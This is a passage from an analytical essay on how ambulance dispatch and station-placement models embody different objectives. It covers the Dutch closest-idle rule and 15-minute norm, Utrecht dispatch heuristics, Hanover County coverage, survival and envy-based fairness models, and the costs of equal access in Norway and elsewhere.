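New York's analysts wrote their objective down, so critics could challenge it. Ambulance dispatchers usually work without a formula and follow the closest-idle rule. In the Dutch province of Utrecht, according to the study *Electric ambulances*, call takers assess the patient and pass the location and urgency to a separate team of dispatchers, who send the closest idle vehicle to urgent calls.

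The rule is neutral only among people who have already called, though it looks neutral overall because it has no weights or trade-off parameter. It treats those callers alike wherever they live, and dispatchers never have to explain to a family why a closer ambulance wasn't sent.

*Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, a doctoral dissertation (Jagtenberg, 2016), gives an example with two towns and two ambulances. Town 2 produces 90% of the calls and Town 1 the other 10%. Ambulance 1 is closer to both towns. Ambulance 2 can reach Town 2 within the 12-minute limit, but not Town 1. Under the closest-idle rule, ambulance 1 is often away serving Town 2, and anyone in Town 1 who needs help in the meantime gets a late arrival. Sending ambulance 2 to Town 2 whenever it is free avoids this, but most patients wait somewhat longer.

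Carter showed in 1972, with Jan Chaiken and Edward Ignall of the RAND fire team, that the rule is not always the best one. *Modeling in out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review of the field, lists several alternatives. In zone dispatch, each ambulance serves its own area first. In priority dispatch, less urgent patients can wait so that urgent ones get help sooner. Other services let an algorithm advise the dispatcher. Jagtenberg objects that simple zone rules don't account for which areas a dispatch leaves uncovered.

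### The fifteen-minute norm

Whether another rule is better depends on the goal, and Dutch regulations set one. Under Article 5 of the national ambulance regulation, each regional service aims to reach 95% of its A1 calls, which get lights and sirens, within 15 minutes. The 15-minute limit is the same in cities and in the countryside.

In Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), a letter to parliament dated June 15, the health minister explained in a footnote why the norm is a share of timely arrivals and not an average. The minister reasoned that a timely arrival matters equally to everybody with the same medical need, so the aim is to reach as many people as possible within an acceptable time. The objection to averages is fair, because many short trips in a city can offset a few very long ones elsewhere. But a share has a similar weakness,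 because once 95% of arrivals are on time, the norm doesn't limit how long the remaining 5% of patients wait, and they could all live in the same few villages. Services are accountable for the norm across the whole region, although from 2026 they must also publish times for each municipality.

Most regions miss the target, according to Ministerie van VWS's *Beleidsreactie op de evaluatie Wet ambulancezorgvoorzieningen* (2026), a memo in which officials advised the minister. In 2024 it took 16 minutes and 51 seconds to reach 95% of A1 patients nationwide, according to the letter to parliament. Call center staff complain that the target rushes triage, the assessment of how urgent a call is. In some regions ambulances leave before triage is complete and regularly have to turn back.

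The government therefore plans to start the clock later. The draft amendment, Ministerie van VWS's *Wijziging van de Regeling ambulancezorgvoorzieningen* (2026), would start the 15 minutes when the call center passes the job to the ambulance crew. The target for A1 calls would stay at 95%. A0 calls, which are for patients whose vital functions are failing and made up 3% of high-urgency dispatches in 2024, would get a new target of 97%. Drimble's *Wijziging streefnorm ambulancezorg* (2026), a notice on a Dutch news site, dates the public consultation to August 20. The draft would take effect on January 1, 2027, so the old norm still applied in early December 2026.

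If triage usually takes about two minutes, the new clock could bring the country close to its A1 target even if no ambulance arrives sooner. Officials acknowledge in the memo that crews will have more time to meet the norm because the number of minutes stays the same. The ambulance sector wanted to drop the A1 norm, but the minister kept it so that health insurers could still hold services accountable for timeliness.

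### Teaching a model to avoid late arrivals

In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) studied how much a different dispatch rule could reduce the share of late arrivals, their main objective. They modeled the problem as a Markov decision process that advances one minute at a time. Jagtenberg's dissertation gives the details.

The state records the location of any new call and whether each ambulance is idle or busy. To keep the number of states down, the model treats an idle ambulance as if it were already at its base, even if it is still driving there. With Utrecht's 217 postal codes and 8 ambulances, there are still 218 × 2⁸, or 55,808, possible states. A realistic fleet of 19 ambulances would have more than 114 million, which was too many, so the team solved the model only for the smaller fleet.

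The action is the choice of an idle ambulance. If any ambulance is free, the model must send one, so it can't hold back the last vehicle in case somebody sicker calls. Chance then determines the next state. A new call may come in, most likely from a populous postal code, and each busy ambulance has a 1 in 38 chance of becoming free, because the average job takes about 38 minutes. That chance is the same after a long drive as after a short one, so the model doesn't count the extra crew time a distant dispatch takes.

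As in Maxwell's Edmonton model, an on-time arrival carries a penalty of 0 and a late one a penalty of 1. A call that comes in when every ambulance is busy carries a penalty of 5. If the modeler replaces the 0 and 1 with the travel time, the same program minimizes the average response time instead.

Some postal codes are within 12 minutes of base 6 and no other base. When the ambulance from base 6 is out, a patient in one of these postal codes will get a late arrival whatever the dispatcher does. The next closest ambulance is at base 3, but sending it would leave the east of the region empty, so the solution for eight ambulances sends one from the west, which is the better choice under this objective. Jagtenberg notes that the longer response time is "not a downside" by this measure, since nobody could have reached the patient in time. The worst-placed patients wait even longer because the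 model penalizes every late arrival equally, though the team did not set out to produce this result.

### The heuristic

For larger fleets the team wrote a heuristic, a shortcut that finds a good answer quickly without guaranteeing the best one. It borrows Daskin's expected coverage, in which q is the chance that an ambulance is busy. The coverage lost by sending ambulance v is:

loss(v) = Σᵢ aᵢ (1 − q) q^(kᵢ − 1), over the points i that v can reach within the threshold

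As before, aᵢ is the share of calls from point i, and kᵢ is the number of idle ambulances within reach of it. Suppose q is 0.3 and a town produces 10% of calls. If v is the only idle ambulance within reach of the town, sending it away lowers expected coverage by 0.10 × 0.7, or 7 percentage points. If a second idle ambulance is within reach, the loss is 2.1 points.

The heuristic first looks for idle ambulances that can reach the patient on time and sends the one with the smallest loss. If none can, it sends the ambulance with the smallest loss in the whole region, regardless of distance.

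In the heuristic, q represents the fraction of time an ambulance is busy, but it also works as a trade-off parameter, because a low q favors the next caller and a high q favors later callers. Jagtenberg suggests starting from the true busy fraction and then choosing a value that performs well in simulations. With eight ambulances, a q of 0.2 gave the fewest late arrivals, although the vehicles were actually busy about 38% of the time. The exact value made little difference to the share of late arrivals.

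### One fewer late arrival, four more hours of waiting

The main test simulated the Utrecht region, which has about 1.2 million residents, with 19 ambulances and an average of one call every ten minutes. The team distributed calls by population rather than by where past calls had come from. The threshold was 12 minutes because Dutch services reserve three of the 15 minutes for the steps before the ambulance leaves.

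| | Closest-idle rule | Heuristic | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals | 5.3% | 4.3% | 18% fewer |
| Average response time | 390 seconds | 535 seconds | 37% longer |

With the heuristic, one fewer ambulance arrives late for every hundred calls, but the hundred patients together wait about four hours longer (100 × 145 seconds). In this simulation, the closest-idle rule narrowly fails the Dutch norm, with 94.7% of arrivals on time, while the heuristic passes with 95.7%. A manager who saw only the official indicator would conclude that the service had improved.

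The 37% increase in the average wait depends partly on when timing starts. Adding the three reserved minutes to both averages gives 9 minutes 30 seconds and 11 minutes 55 seconds, an increase of about 25%. The reduction in late arrivals also varies. In a later book chapter, *Optimal ambulance dispatching*, Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2017) report a reduction of 13%, rather than 18%, for a realistic Dutch region.

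The researchers write that "we do not claim that our heuristic is practically preferable" to the closest-idle rule. In the dissertation, Jagtenberg expects decision makers to choose the closest-idle rule in realistic cases because of the heuristic's longest waits. In the test with eight ambulances, more patients got help within 12 minutes under the heuristic than under the closest-idle rule, but the heuristic did worse beyond that point.

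They draw a narrower conclusion, and I think it is the right one to draw from these numbers.

Managers who say that their only goal is to reduce the share of late arrivals can no longer defend the closest-idle rule as nearly optimal. To justify keeping it, they have to say that they also care about how long other patients wait.

### Two calls

Two hypothetical calls illustrate what the share of late arrivals leaves out. An arrival counts as late after 15 minutes, and a dispatcher can handle the calls in three ways.

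| Plan | First patient waits | Second patient waits | Late arrivals | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |
| B | 14 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 | 27 minutes |
| C | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 0 | 14 minutes |

Plans A and B get the same score, since 4 and 14 minutes both count as on time, and 16 and 40 both count as late. An optimizer that counts late arrivals will switch from A to B if this gives any future caller a slightly better chance of an on-time arrival. Most people would reject that trade. Plan C is harder to judge because it has fewer late arrivals than A, but the first patient waits ten minutes longer so that the second can wait two minutes less.

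Whether those ten minutes matter is a medical question. According to the health minister's letter, it came up repeatedly in talks with local officials that an extra minute makes no difference to the outcome of many A1 calls. If that is true, the longer average in Utrecht may do less harm than one would expect from the 37% figure. But it would also weaken the case for the threshold, because the sixteenth minute would be no more harmful than the others. The minister considers it evident that every minute counts for A0 patients. The Utrecht simulation treats all patients as equally urgent, so it can't show how the heuristic would affect A0 patients.

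van der Zee (2016), in *Dynamic Ambulance Redeployment and Ambulance Dispatching*, a bachelor's thesis, tries a compromise. Among the ambulances that can arrive on time, the policy picks the one with the best weighted sum of short travel time and small coverage loss. If none can arrive on time, it sends the closest. In another simulation of Utrecht, this cut late arrivals by 9.4%. The simulations differ, so the gap between 9.4% and 18% is not a clean measure of what the compromise costs. Still, van der Zee's policy shows that a dispatcher can reduce late arrivals without sending a distant ambulance to a patient who is already going to wait too long.

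### A dispatcher who knows the future

To measure how much better any dispatch rule could do, Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei (2016), in *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services*, compared two rules with an imaginary planner who knows the time and place of every call in advance. They simulated Utrecht with 25 ambulances and a call every 6.4 minutes, and drew 1,000 random sequences of calls for each setting. The closest-idle rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as the planner, and the coverage heuristic from the earlier study produced about 1.9 times as many.

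The paper also reports that 3.5% of arrivals were late under the closest-idle rule, 2.6% under the heuristic and 1.5% under the planner. These figures don't quite fit the headline ratios, since 3.5 divided by 1.5 is only 2.3. They are closer to the results for a setting with 10% fewer calls than normal, where the ratios were about 2.5 and 1.7. With 10% more calls than normal, the ratios rose to about 3.0 and 2.0.

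Even dispatching with perfect foresight would leave about 53% of the heuristic's late arrivals, so removing those would take more ambulances, different bases or faster crews. Lack of foresight explains only part of the closest-idle rule's poor score, because the heuristic also has no foresight and still closes about half the gap between that rule and perfect foresight.

It cannot show where the best real rule would fall between the heuristic and the planner. The researchers also prove that the advantage of foresight can be unlimited in unlucky cases. They place one ambulance in each of two towns, 13 minutes apart, with a 12-minute threshold. After a wrong choice on the first call, later calls can be timed so that the only free ambulance is always in the wrong town. No rule can guarantee avoiding this without foresight, because either first choice can turn out to be wrong. The researchers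 consider such sequences unlikely in practice, but because they are possible, a high ratio alone doesn't prove that a rule is bad.

Like the heuristic, the planner minimizes the number of late arrivals regardless of how late they are, so the "2.7 times" figure doesn't measure average or longest waits. The simplified simulation also assumes that every ambulance is busy for exactly 37 minutes after reaching a patient, that at least one is always free, and that every sequence starts with the whole fleet idle.

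### What the closest-idle rule optimizes

The closest-idle rule minimizes the response time of the current call. It solves the Markov decision process when the cost is response time and the discount factor γ is zero, which gives later callers no weight.

In practice, the closest-idle rule also seems to come close to minimizing the average response time. In Jagtenberg's two-town example, the policy with the lowest average was roughly the same as the rule. With eight ambulances in Utrecht, the model that minimized the average produced a spread of response times "remarkably similar" to the rule's, although the team stopped the calculation before it had fully converged. In Schmid's work on Vienna, adding flexible dispatch to a system that already repositioned its ambulances cut the average only from 4.05 to 4.01 minutes, according to the benchmark paper, so most of the 13% improvement that Schmid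 reported probably came from moving idle ambulances. The rule does not minimize the average in every case, as the three-base example showed.

Dutch dispatchers are held to a norm that counts late arrivals, but they follow a rule that mostly shortens the average wait, the measure the minister rejects in a footnote. The rule makes some ambulances late that could have been on time, though it also protects patients from the trades in plan B. A program written only to satisfy Article 5 would remove that protection unless the programmers added it to the model, for example with a penalty that rises with every minute of delay, or a constraint that sends the closest ambulance whenever none can arrive on time.

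## Hanover County, Virginia: one county under several objectives

The Utrecht simulations produced two quite different ambulance services for the same region, depending on what the program counted. Researchers took this kind of comparison further in Hanover County, which runs from the suburbs of Richmond, Virginia, into open countryside. From about 2009, they used the county's emergency calls to test models that maximized coverage, maximized survival or minimized one of several kinds of unfairness. The stations and patients barely change between studies, so most of the difference between the plans comes from the objective.

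Chanta's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities Between Service*, reports that Hanover County covered 474 square miles, about 70% of them rural, and had about 97,000 residents. It had 16 ambulance stations, six urban and ten rural. Chanta divided the map into squares about two miles on a side and kept the 122 squares that had produced life-threatening calls in 2007, 1,711 calls in all. Chanta converted the county's nine-minute threshold into a straight-line distance of four miles.

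Hanover County is convenient to study because it supplied its records and Laura McLay, who led much of this work, was at Virginia Commonwealth University in nearby Richmond. The problem is also small. There are only 4,368 ways to place five ambulances at 16 stations, with no more than one at each, so Chanta could check the optimizer's answers by trying every combination. Later dissertations reused the data, one in a scaled-up version. Hanover's mix of suburb and countryside is also relevant to the rest of Virginia. In 2004 JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, found that all Virginians had access to some emergency medical service, but that response times and the availability of paramedics varied across the state.

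### What coverage leaves out

Chanta started with expected coverage, which accounts for the chance that ambulances are busy. With five ambulances, each busy about 30% of the time, the optimizer put two at each of two urban stations and one at a rural station. That plan would reach an expected 1,260 of the 1,711 calls on time, or 74%, but 63 rural zones would have no ambulance within range.

Chanta then added a second goal, in three versions. A weighted sum would have missed some of the compromises, so Chanta imposed the second goal as a constraint and tightened it step by step. The table shows the plan at each version's tightest setting.

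| Second goal | Expected calls covered | Rural zones uncovered | All zones uncovered | Longest distance to a station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,260 | 63 | 69 | 18 |
| Shorten the longest distance | 1,150 | 36 | 42 | 8 |
| Fewest uncovered rural zones | 515 | 26 | 45 | 10 |
| Fewest uncovered zones of any kind | 1,091 | 32 | 36 | 10 |

(The distances are in grid units. Chanta treats a unit as two miles in one chapter and apparently as one mile in another.)

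All three goals are meant to be fair to rural areas, but they lead to different plans. Minimizing uncovered rural zones covers six more rural zones than minimizing uncovered zones of any kind, but it covers 15 fewer urban zones and fewer than half as many calls.

Milder settings sacrifice much less coverage. Covering 22 fewer expected calls, a loss of less than 2%, reduces the number of uncovered rural zones from 63 to 46. Covering 50 fewer, a loss of about 4%, reduces it to 41. Coverage falls steeply at the end, where going from 30 uncovered rural zones to 26 cuts expected coverage from 1,082 calls to 515.

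Whether the mild compromise counts as a loss depends on how coverage is defined. Under the plan that maximizes expected coverage, 296 calls came from zones with no ambulance in range, compared with 219 under the plan with 46 uncovered rural zones. Expected coverage is still lower in the second plan because the ambulances that would have backed up the busy urban stations are in rural areas instead.

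### From minutes to survivors

All these plans depend on the nine-minute threshold. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, proposed dropping it. They take it as given that an ambulance service exists to keep patients alive, and that coverage is a stand-in for this. Their basic model fixes the number of stations and changes the objective:

maximize Σᵢ aᵢ s(tᵢ)

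Here aᵢ is the number of calls from point i, tᵢ is the response time from the closest station in use, and s is a survival curve.

Almost all the medical evidence for such curves comes from cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Erkut and colleagues found four usable formulas, based on patients in King County, Washington; in King County and Tucson, Arizona; in and around Amsterdam; and in several Ontario municipalities. The formula from King County and Tucson, which Valenzuela and others published in 1997, is:

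s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.260 + 0.106C + 0.139D))

C is the number of minutes from collapse to CPR (chest compressions that keep some blood moving), and D is the number of minutes from collapse to an electric shock from a defibrillator. An extra minute's delay in both lowers the odds of survival by about 22%. Chanta assumed that somebody calls for help one minute after the collapse and that the crew starts CPR and gives the shock as soon as it arrives. Both C and D then equal t + 1, which gives:

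s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.015 + 0.245t))

The Ontario formula uses the response time directly: s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t)).

| Response time | Survival, Chanta's curve | Survival, Ontario curve | Score under nine-minute coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% | 34% | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 28% | 15% | 1 |
| 9 minutes | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 4% | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0 |

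The curves differ partly because the studies included different patients. Valenzuela's patients all had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct, while the Ontario study included everyone whom crews treated for cardiac arrest. But both curves fall fastest in the first few minutes, where coverage stays at 1, and barely move between nine minutes and ten, where coverage drops to 0.

Erkut and colleagues say that perhaps the best evidence that speed matters comes from casinos, where security cameras recorded the exact moment of collapse and trained guards had defibrillators. Of the patients shocked within three minutes, 74% survived, compared with 49% of those shocked later. This supports the steep early part of the curve, but few ambulances arrive that early. Erkut and colleagues also cite a study that found little evidence that tightening response-time targets improves survival, unless the new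 target is below five minutes.

They tested their model on Edmonton, with 180 demand points and 16 possible stations. Depending on the number of stations, maximizing coverage produced up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the best plan, and minimizing the average distance produced up to 23.5% fewer. Minimizing the average does badly because every minute counts equally. Cutting a wait from 20 minutes to 10 improves the average as much as cutting one from 10 minutes to zero, but on Chanta's curve it raises the chance of survival by 7 percentage points instead of 42. Thirteen stations were enough to cover all of Edmonton, so a fourteenth did not improve the coverage score, although it would have saved more patients.

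The gap between coverage and survival models shrinks as the models become more realistic. When Erkut and colleagues let travel times vary at random, the largest loss from maximizing coverage was 5.3% and the average loss was 0.9%. When they also allowed for busy ambulances, the survival model did better in 43 of 126 trials, the coverage model did better in 32, and they tied in 51. Random travel times narrow the gap because an ambulance with an expected drive of eight minutes is sometimes late and one with an expected drive of ten is sometimes on time, so expected coverage declines gradually with distance, much as survival does. Erkut and colleagues call the standard covering approach "a blunt tool", which is fair, but a service already using one of the better coverage models would have gained little by switching to a survival model.

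Maximizing survivors is a value choice too. Because it counts every life equally, it can disadvantage thinly populated places. In an example adapted from the paper, town A has ten cardiac arrests for every one in town B, 18 minutes away. From a station halfway between them, an ambulance reaches everybody in nine minutes, and each patient has a 10% chance of survival on Chanta's curve. Moving the station into A raises the chance there to 50%, so about five of every 11 patients survive instead of one, but it lowers the chance in B to about 1%.

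### Most urgent calls are not cardiac arrests

The obvious objection to a cardiac arrest curve is that few patients are in cardiac arrest. In 2004 the ambulance service in Calgary, Canada, answered 14,152 calls of the highest priority. Erkut and colleagues count 2,463 of them, or 17%, as heart-related, but 1,865 of those were for chest pain. The other 598, about 4% of all highest-priority calls, were categorized as "cardiac arrest" or "heart problems".

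The Edmonton experiment nevertheless applied the cardiac arrest curve to every urgent call, which inflates the number of survivors. In the paper's example, a tenth station would save an average of 15 more lives a year "in cardiac arrest cases", but the calculation used all top-priority calls. If only 4% of those were cardiac arrests, as in Calgary, the station would save less than one cardiac arrest patient a year. The percentage comparisons are more reliable, provided that cardiac arrests happen in the same places as other urgent calls.

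Erkut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that the usual eight- or nine-minute standards share it, since they also came from studies of cardiac arrest. They argue that speed matters in many other emergencies too. The ten most common categories unrelated to the heart, such as breathing problems, traffic accidents and convulsions, bring the total to almost 80% of Calgary's top-priority calls. Their remedy is to give each type of patient, c, its own curve:

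maximize Σ꜀ Σᵢ a꜀ᵢ s꜀(tᵢ)

Most of those curves did not exist when they wrote. Even a full set would not settle how to weigh a broken hip, because delay there usually means an hour of pain rather than death. To include that pain, the modeler has to decide how much it counts relative to survival, and leaving it out gives it a weight of zero.

Other models sort patients by priority instead, including those in *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity* (McLay and Mayorga, 2013) and *Identifying trade‐offs in equity and efficiency for simultaneously optimizing location and multipriority* (Enayati, Mayorga and colleagues, 2019). This approach doesn't require a survival curve for every illness, but somebody still has to decide how much more a high-priority call counts than a low-priority one.

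The profession has also been moving away from judging services by a single number. *Joint Position Statement on EMS Performance Measures Beyond Response Times* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2024), endorsed by American associations of ambulance services and emergency physicians, recommends using a broad range of indicators. Wales has since moved its official measures toward patient outcomes.

### Seven minutes or ten

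A service that keeps a response-time threshold can still choose one that is good for survival. In 2010 McLay and Maria Mayorga, an engineer at Clemson University, used Hanover's data to compare how many patients would survive under the plans that different thresholds produced. Placing ambulances to maximize coverage at seven or eight minutes also maximized survival. Thresholds of nine and ten minutes produced more equal outcomes, with better survival in rural areas.

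An invented example shows how a laxer threshold can help the people who wait longest. Two ambulances serve a larger suburb with 45% of the cardiac arrests, a smaller suburb with 40%, and a village with 15%. An ambulance takes 2 minutes to reach patients in its own community, 8.5 minutes to get from one suburb to the other, and 20 minutes to get from either suburb to the village.

| Threshold | Ambulances | Survival in larger suburb | Survival in smaller suburb | Survival in village | Survivors per 100 patients |
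|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | One in each suburb | 38% | 38% | 1% | 32.7 |
| 9 minutes | Larger suburb and village | 38% | 11% | 38% | 27.5 |

With a threshold of eight minutes, each suburb needs its own ambulance, and covering both suburbs counts for more than covering the village. At nine minutes, one ambulance covers both suburbs, which frees the other for the village. Coverage rises to 100%, but that figure doesn't reflect the longer wait in the smaller suburb.

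The example was designed to reproduce McLay and Mayorga's pattern. On another map the switch could come at a different number of minutes, or not at all, so their result is no reason for other counties to prefer eight minutes to nine. In Hanover, cutting the threshold from nine minutes to eight would have looked like a tougher standard, but an optimizer pursuing it would probably have moved ambulances away from rural patients.

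### Envy between zones

The threshold affected rural patients as a side effect. Chanta, working with Mayorga, McLay and Mary Kurz, wrote a fairness goal directly into the objective of the p-envy model, where p is the number of ambulances. The model assigns a zone envy toward another zone if its own ambulance has farther to travel, and the amount of envy is the difference in distance. Each gap counts only for the worse-off zone.

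The nearest ambulance may be out on a call, so the model also compares the second-closest ambulances, the third-closest and so on:

minimize Σₗ Σᵢ Σₖ wₗ hᵢ × max(0, dᵢₗ − dₖₗ)

Here dᵢₗ is the distance from zone i to its l-th closest ambulance, k indexes the zones that zone i might envy, hᵢ is zone i's share of all calls, and wₗ is a station weight that sets how much the l-th closest ambulance matters.

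Chanta illustrates the calculation with three zones, two ambulances, and station weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Share of calls | Distance to closest ambulance | Distance to second-closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Zone 2 | 30% | 4 | 8 |
| Zone 3 | 50% | 5 | 10 |

For the closest ambulance, Zone 2 has an envy of 2 toward Zone 1, and Zone 3 has an envy of 3 toward Zone 1 and 1 toward Zone 2. These add 0.6 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4), or 1.56, to the total. The same calculation for the second-closest ambulance adds 0.4 × (0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 10), or 2.72, for a total of 4.28. Moving one ambulance to the remaining station, near Zone 3, reduces the total to 1.56, the lowest possible.

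For Hanover, Chanta used a queueing model to set each station weight to the chance that the l-th closest ambulance responds. With five ambulances, the weights are about 0.70 for the closest, 0.19 for the second-closest and 0.06 for the third-closest. This choice is sensible because it ties envy to the service people actually get. A planner could instead weight all the ambulances equally, which would put more emphasis on backup.

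An envy score, like other measures of inequality, can improve even when nobody is better off. If two zones are 3 and 9 miles from an ambulance, moving the ambulance so that both are 9 miles away eliminates envy. Moving it so that both are 15 miles away would score equally well.

In Hanover this problem stayed mostly theoretical. Chanta compared p-envy with maximal coverage, the p-center problem (which minimizes the longest distance) and the Gini coefficient (which is zero when all distances are equal). The table shows the results for five ambulances. These coverage figures don't account for the chance that a vehicle is busy, so they are higher than the expected coverage reported earlier.

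| What the model optimizes | Calls covered | Total envy | Longest distance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-envy | 1,524 | 64 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Maximal coverage | 1,559 | 79 | 12 | 0.32 |
| p-center | 1,173 | 130 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Gini coefficient | 776 | 146 | 8 | 0.25 |

Three of these models are designed for equity, and each does best on its own measure. The p-envy plan has the least envy, but its worst-off zone is one and a half times as far from an ambulance as the worst-off zone in the p-center plan. The Gini plan has the most equal distances, but it leaves more than half the calls uncovered and has more than twice the total envy of the p-envy plan. Maximal coverage, which isn't designed for fairness, produces less envy than the p-center or Gini plan. A county could call any of the three plans equitable and cite a published model in support.

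With fleets of five to ten ambulances, the p-envy model covered only 0.5% to 2.4% fewer calls than the maximum. Coverage fell from 1,628 calls to 1,618 when the fleet grew from seven ambulances to eight, because the optimizer used the additional ambulance to reduce envy.

Chanta calls it unexpected that improving fairness reduces coverage so little. The main reason is probably hᵢ, which multiplies each zone's envy by its share of the calls. A suburban zone with 5% of the calls gets ten times the weight of a rural zone with 0.5%, so reducing envy and covering calls both favor placing ambulances in the suburbs. Chanta's p-center and Gini models weight all zones equally, as Chanta notes when explaining their poor results. The comparison therefore mixes two questions, how to measure unfairness and whether busy zones should count for more. Running the Gini model with the same weights would have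 helped to separate them.

In a later chapter, Chanta measures envy by the chance of survival instead of distance, which changes how much each zone's envy counts. Under the distance measure, a zone 20 minutes from help has as much envy toward a zone 10 minutes away as the closer zone has toward a place next door to a station. Under the survival measure, the remote zone's envy is only about a sixth of the closer zone's, because patients who wait 10 minutes already have a poor chance of surviving.

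The survival version of p-envy saved an average of 548 of the 1,711 patients across the six fleet sizes, compared with 421 under maximal coverage. With other station weights, the average ranged from 530 to 541. Chanta concludes that reducing envy saves more lives than the other objectives in the test. But the test left out the objective that Erkut and colleagues proposed, which directly maximizes expected survivors. Under the same assumptions, an envy plan can at best tie with the plan that objective produces. Chanta also applies the cardiac arrest curve to every life-threatening call, so the totals are useful for ranking plans but not as forecasts.

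### Fairness to patients and to crews

McLay and Mayorga (2013) use a Markov decision process to decide which ambulance to send to each patient, given the patient's priority. The dispatch policy must satisfy four equity constraints, two for patients and two for crews. Sreekanth (2017), in *Equity Constrained Dispatching Model of Emergency Medical Services*, rebuilt the model as a simulation with the same split between patient and crew constraints, and compared its policy with one that sends ambulances by proximity.

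Crews rarely appear in the ambulance literature except as a cost. McLay and Mayorga cite research on stress and job satisfaction among emergency medical technicians, including an article called "Non-urgent is no fun". A crew can legitimately complain if it does far more work than its colleagues or gets only trivial calls.

Modelers add fairness to such a model by limiting a policy's average results over a long period. For example, a constraint might require that at least 80% of urgent calls in every zone get an on-time ambulance, or that no crew be more than 10% busier than another. The optimizer then looks for the best policy within those limits. Tightening a limit slightly and solving the model again shows how much the change increases late arrivals or waiting time.

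When constraints apply to averages, the best policy may have to be partly random. For instance, it might send one ambulance to seven out of ten identical calls and a different ambulance to the other three. The long-run figures are then fair, but chance decides which patients get the slower ambulance.

Fairness to crews can conflict with fairness to patients. Suppose a suburb has nine calls a day and the countryside has one. Each has an ambulance 5 minutes from its own callers and 20 minutes from the other area's. If each ambulance serves its own area, every patient waits 5 minutes, but the suburban crew does nine jobs and the rural crew does one. If each crew must do five jobs, the rural crew drives to the suburb four times a day. The average wait rises to 11 minutes, and nobody covers the countryside during those trips. With a looser limit that gives the suburban crew seven jobs and the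 rural crew three, the average wait is 8 minutes.

However, Chanta notes that rural crews get so few calls that they have trouble keeping up their medical skills. Sharing the work might improve the care they give rural patients, a benefit that no model based on response times would measure.

Enayati and colleagues' model selects bases and dispatch rules together for calls of several priorities. It searches for solutions that do well on several measures of efficiency and equity at once, without choosing a single definition of equity, and produces a set of plans on the Pareto frontier. Officials can use these plans to compare compromises and see what balance their present policy strikes, much as they could use Rider's model for fire companies.

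The joint approach did better than sending the closest available ambulance, particularly on the equity measures. This fits an earlier finding by Toro-Díaz, one of the paper's authors, that departing from that rule helped mainly with goals such as fairness. Two other authors, Mayorga and Laura Albert (who previously published as McLay), worked on the Hanover research. But the paper's abstract describes its data only as "a real-world data set", so its trade-off curves should not be read as results for Hanover.

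Similar gaps appear outside the county. In *Stochastic Emergency Medical Service Vehicle Location Problem*, a doctoral thesis from Turkey, Akdoğan (2023) compared several location models in simulations of artificial regions and found that those that optimized a single overall measure left room to improve equity.

### What the county adopted

Hanover did act on some of this research. In 2009 VCU News reported on McLay's work on where to station ambulances and "quick response vehicles", SUVs that carry medical equipment. McLay had consulted Joseph Ornato, the operational medical director of Hanover's ambulance service. In 2010 the county won an award from the National Association of Counties (NACo). NACo's *Next-Generation Emergency Medical Response Through Data Analysis & Planning* (2010) credits optimization models that Hanover and VCU built from the county's call history to find the best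 placement and mix of its existing resources.

The county then replaced some ambulances and fire engines with three of these vehicles in a pilot program. According to *Hanover County Improves Its Response to Emergency Medical 911 Patients*, the county based this decision on models that estimated the effect on its own performance measure, the share of patients a crew reaches within nine minutes of dispatch. Two years of data showed that crews reached an additional 4.9% of high-priority patients within nine minutes, without higher personnel costs.

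Coverage, which the county already reported, was therefore the objective that demonstrably influenced its decisions. Nothing public indicates that Hanover adopted the p-envy model, a survival objective or equity constraints on dispatch. According to the evaluation, responses became faster "across all patients", but a countywide gain of 4.9% could come mostly from the suburbs. The county would have to publish results by zone to show whether responses also became faster in the rural zones.

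## Equal access in Germany, Iceland and Norway: what fairness costs and how it is defined

A planner who wants to save as many lives as possible won't give urban and rural areas the same ambulance service. In *Spatial allocation of emergency medical services*, Felder and Brinkmann (2002) describe the choice as "minimising the death rate or providing equal access".

The square root law from New York shows why the two goals conflict. In an invented example, a town and a rural district of equal area share 18 ambulances. The town has 1,000 life-threatening calls a year and the district has 100. The average response time in each area is 36/√n minutes, where n is the number of ambulances there. Every minute of waiting adds one percentage point to a patient's risk of death.

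| Plan | Ambulances (town, country) | Response time, town | Response time, country | Deaths from waiting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | 9, 9 | 12.0 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 132 |
| Fewest deaths | 15, 3 | 9.3 minutes | 20.8 minutes | 114 |

Compared with equal access, the second plan saves about 27 people a year in the town and loses about 9 in the country.

Under equal access, the cost of saving a life also differs between the two places. Suppose an ambulance costs €600,000 a year and each place starts with nine. Adding one in the town would save about six lives a year, at roughly €97,000 per life. Adding one in the country would shorten the wait by the same 37 seconds, but for one-tenth as many patients, so each life saved would cost about €970,000. Under the plan with the fewest deaths, adding an ambulance in either place would cost a little over €200,000 per life saved.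 A survival curve that is steep in the first minutes, like the ones in the Hanover research, would probably make that plan favor the town even more.

### Equal access as a right

One reply is that every resident has the same claim to emergency help, however few people live nearby, so the total is the wrong thing to count. Norway comes close to this position. According to *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning* (Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues, 2021), equality in health care is a declared aim there despite large differences in population density, and the country regards helicopters as essential to equal access.

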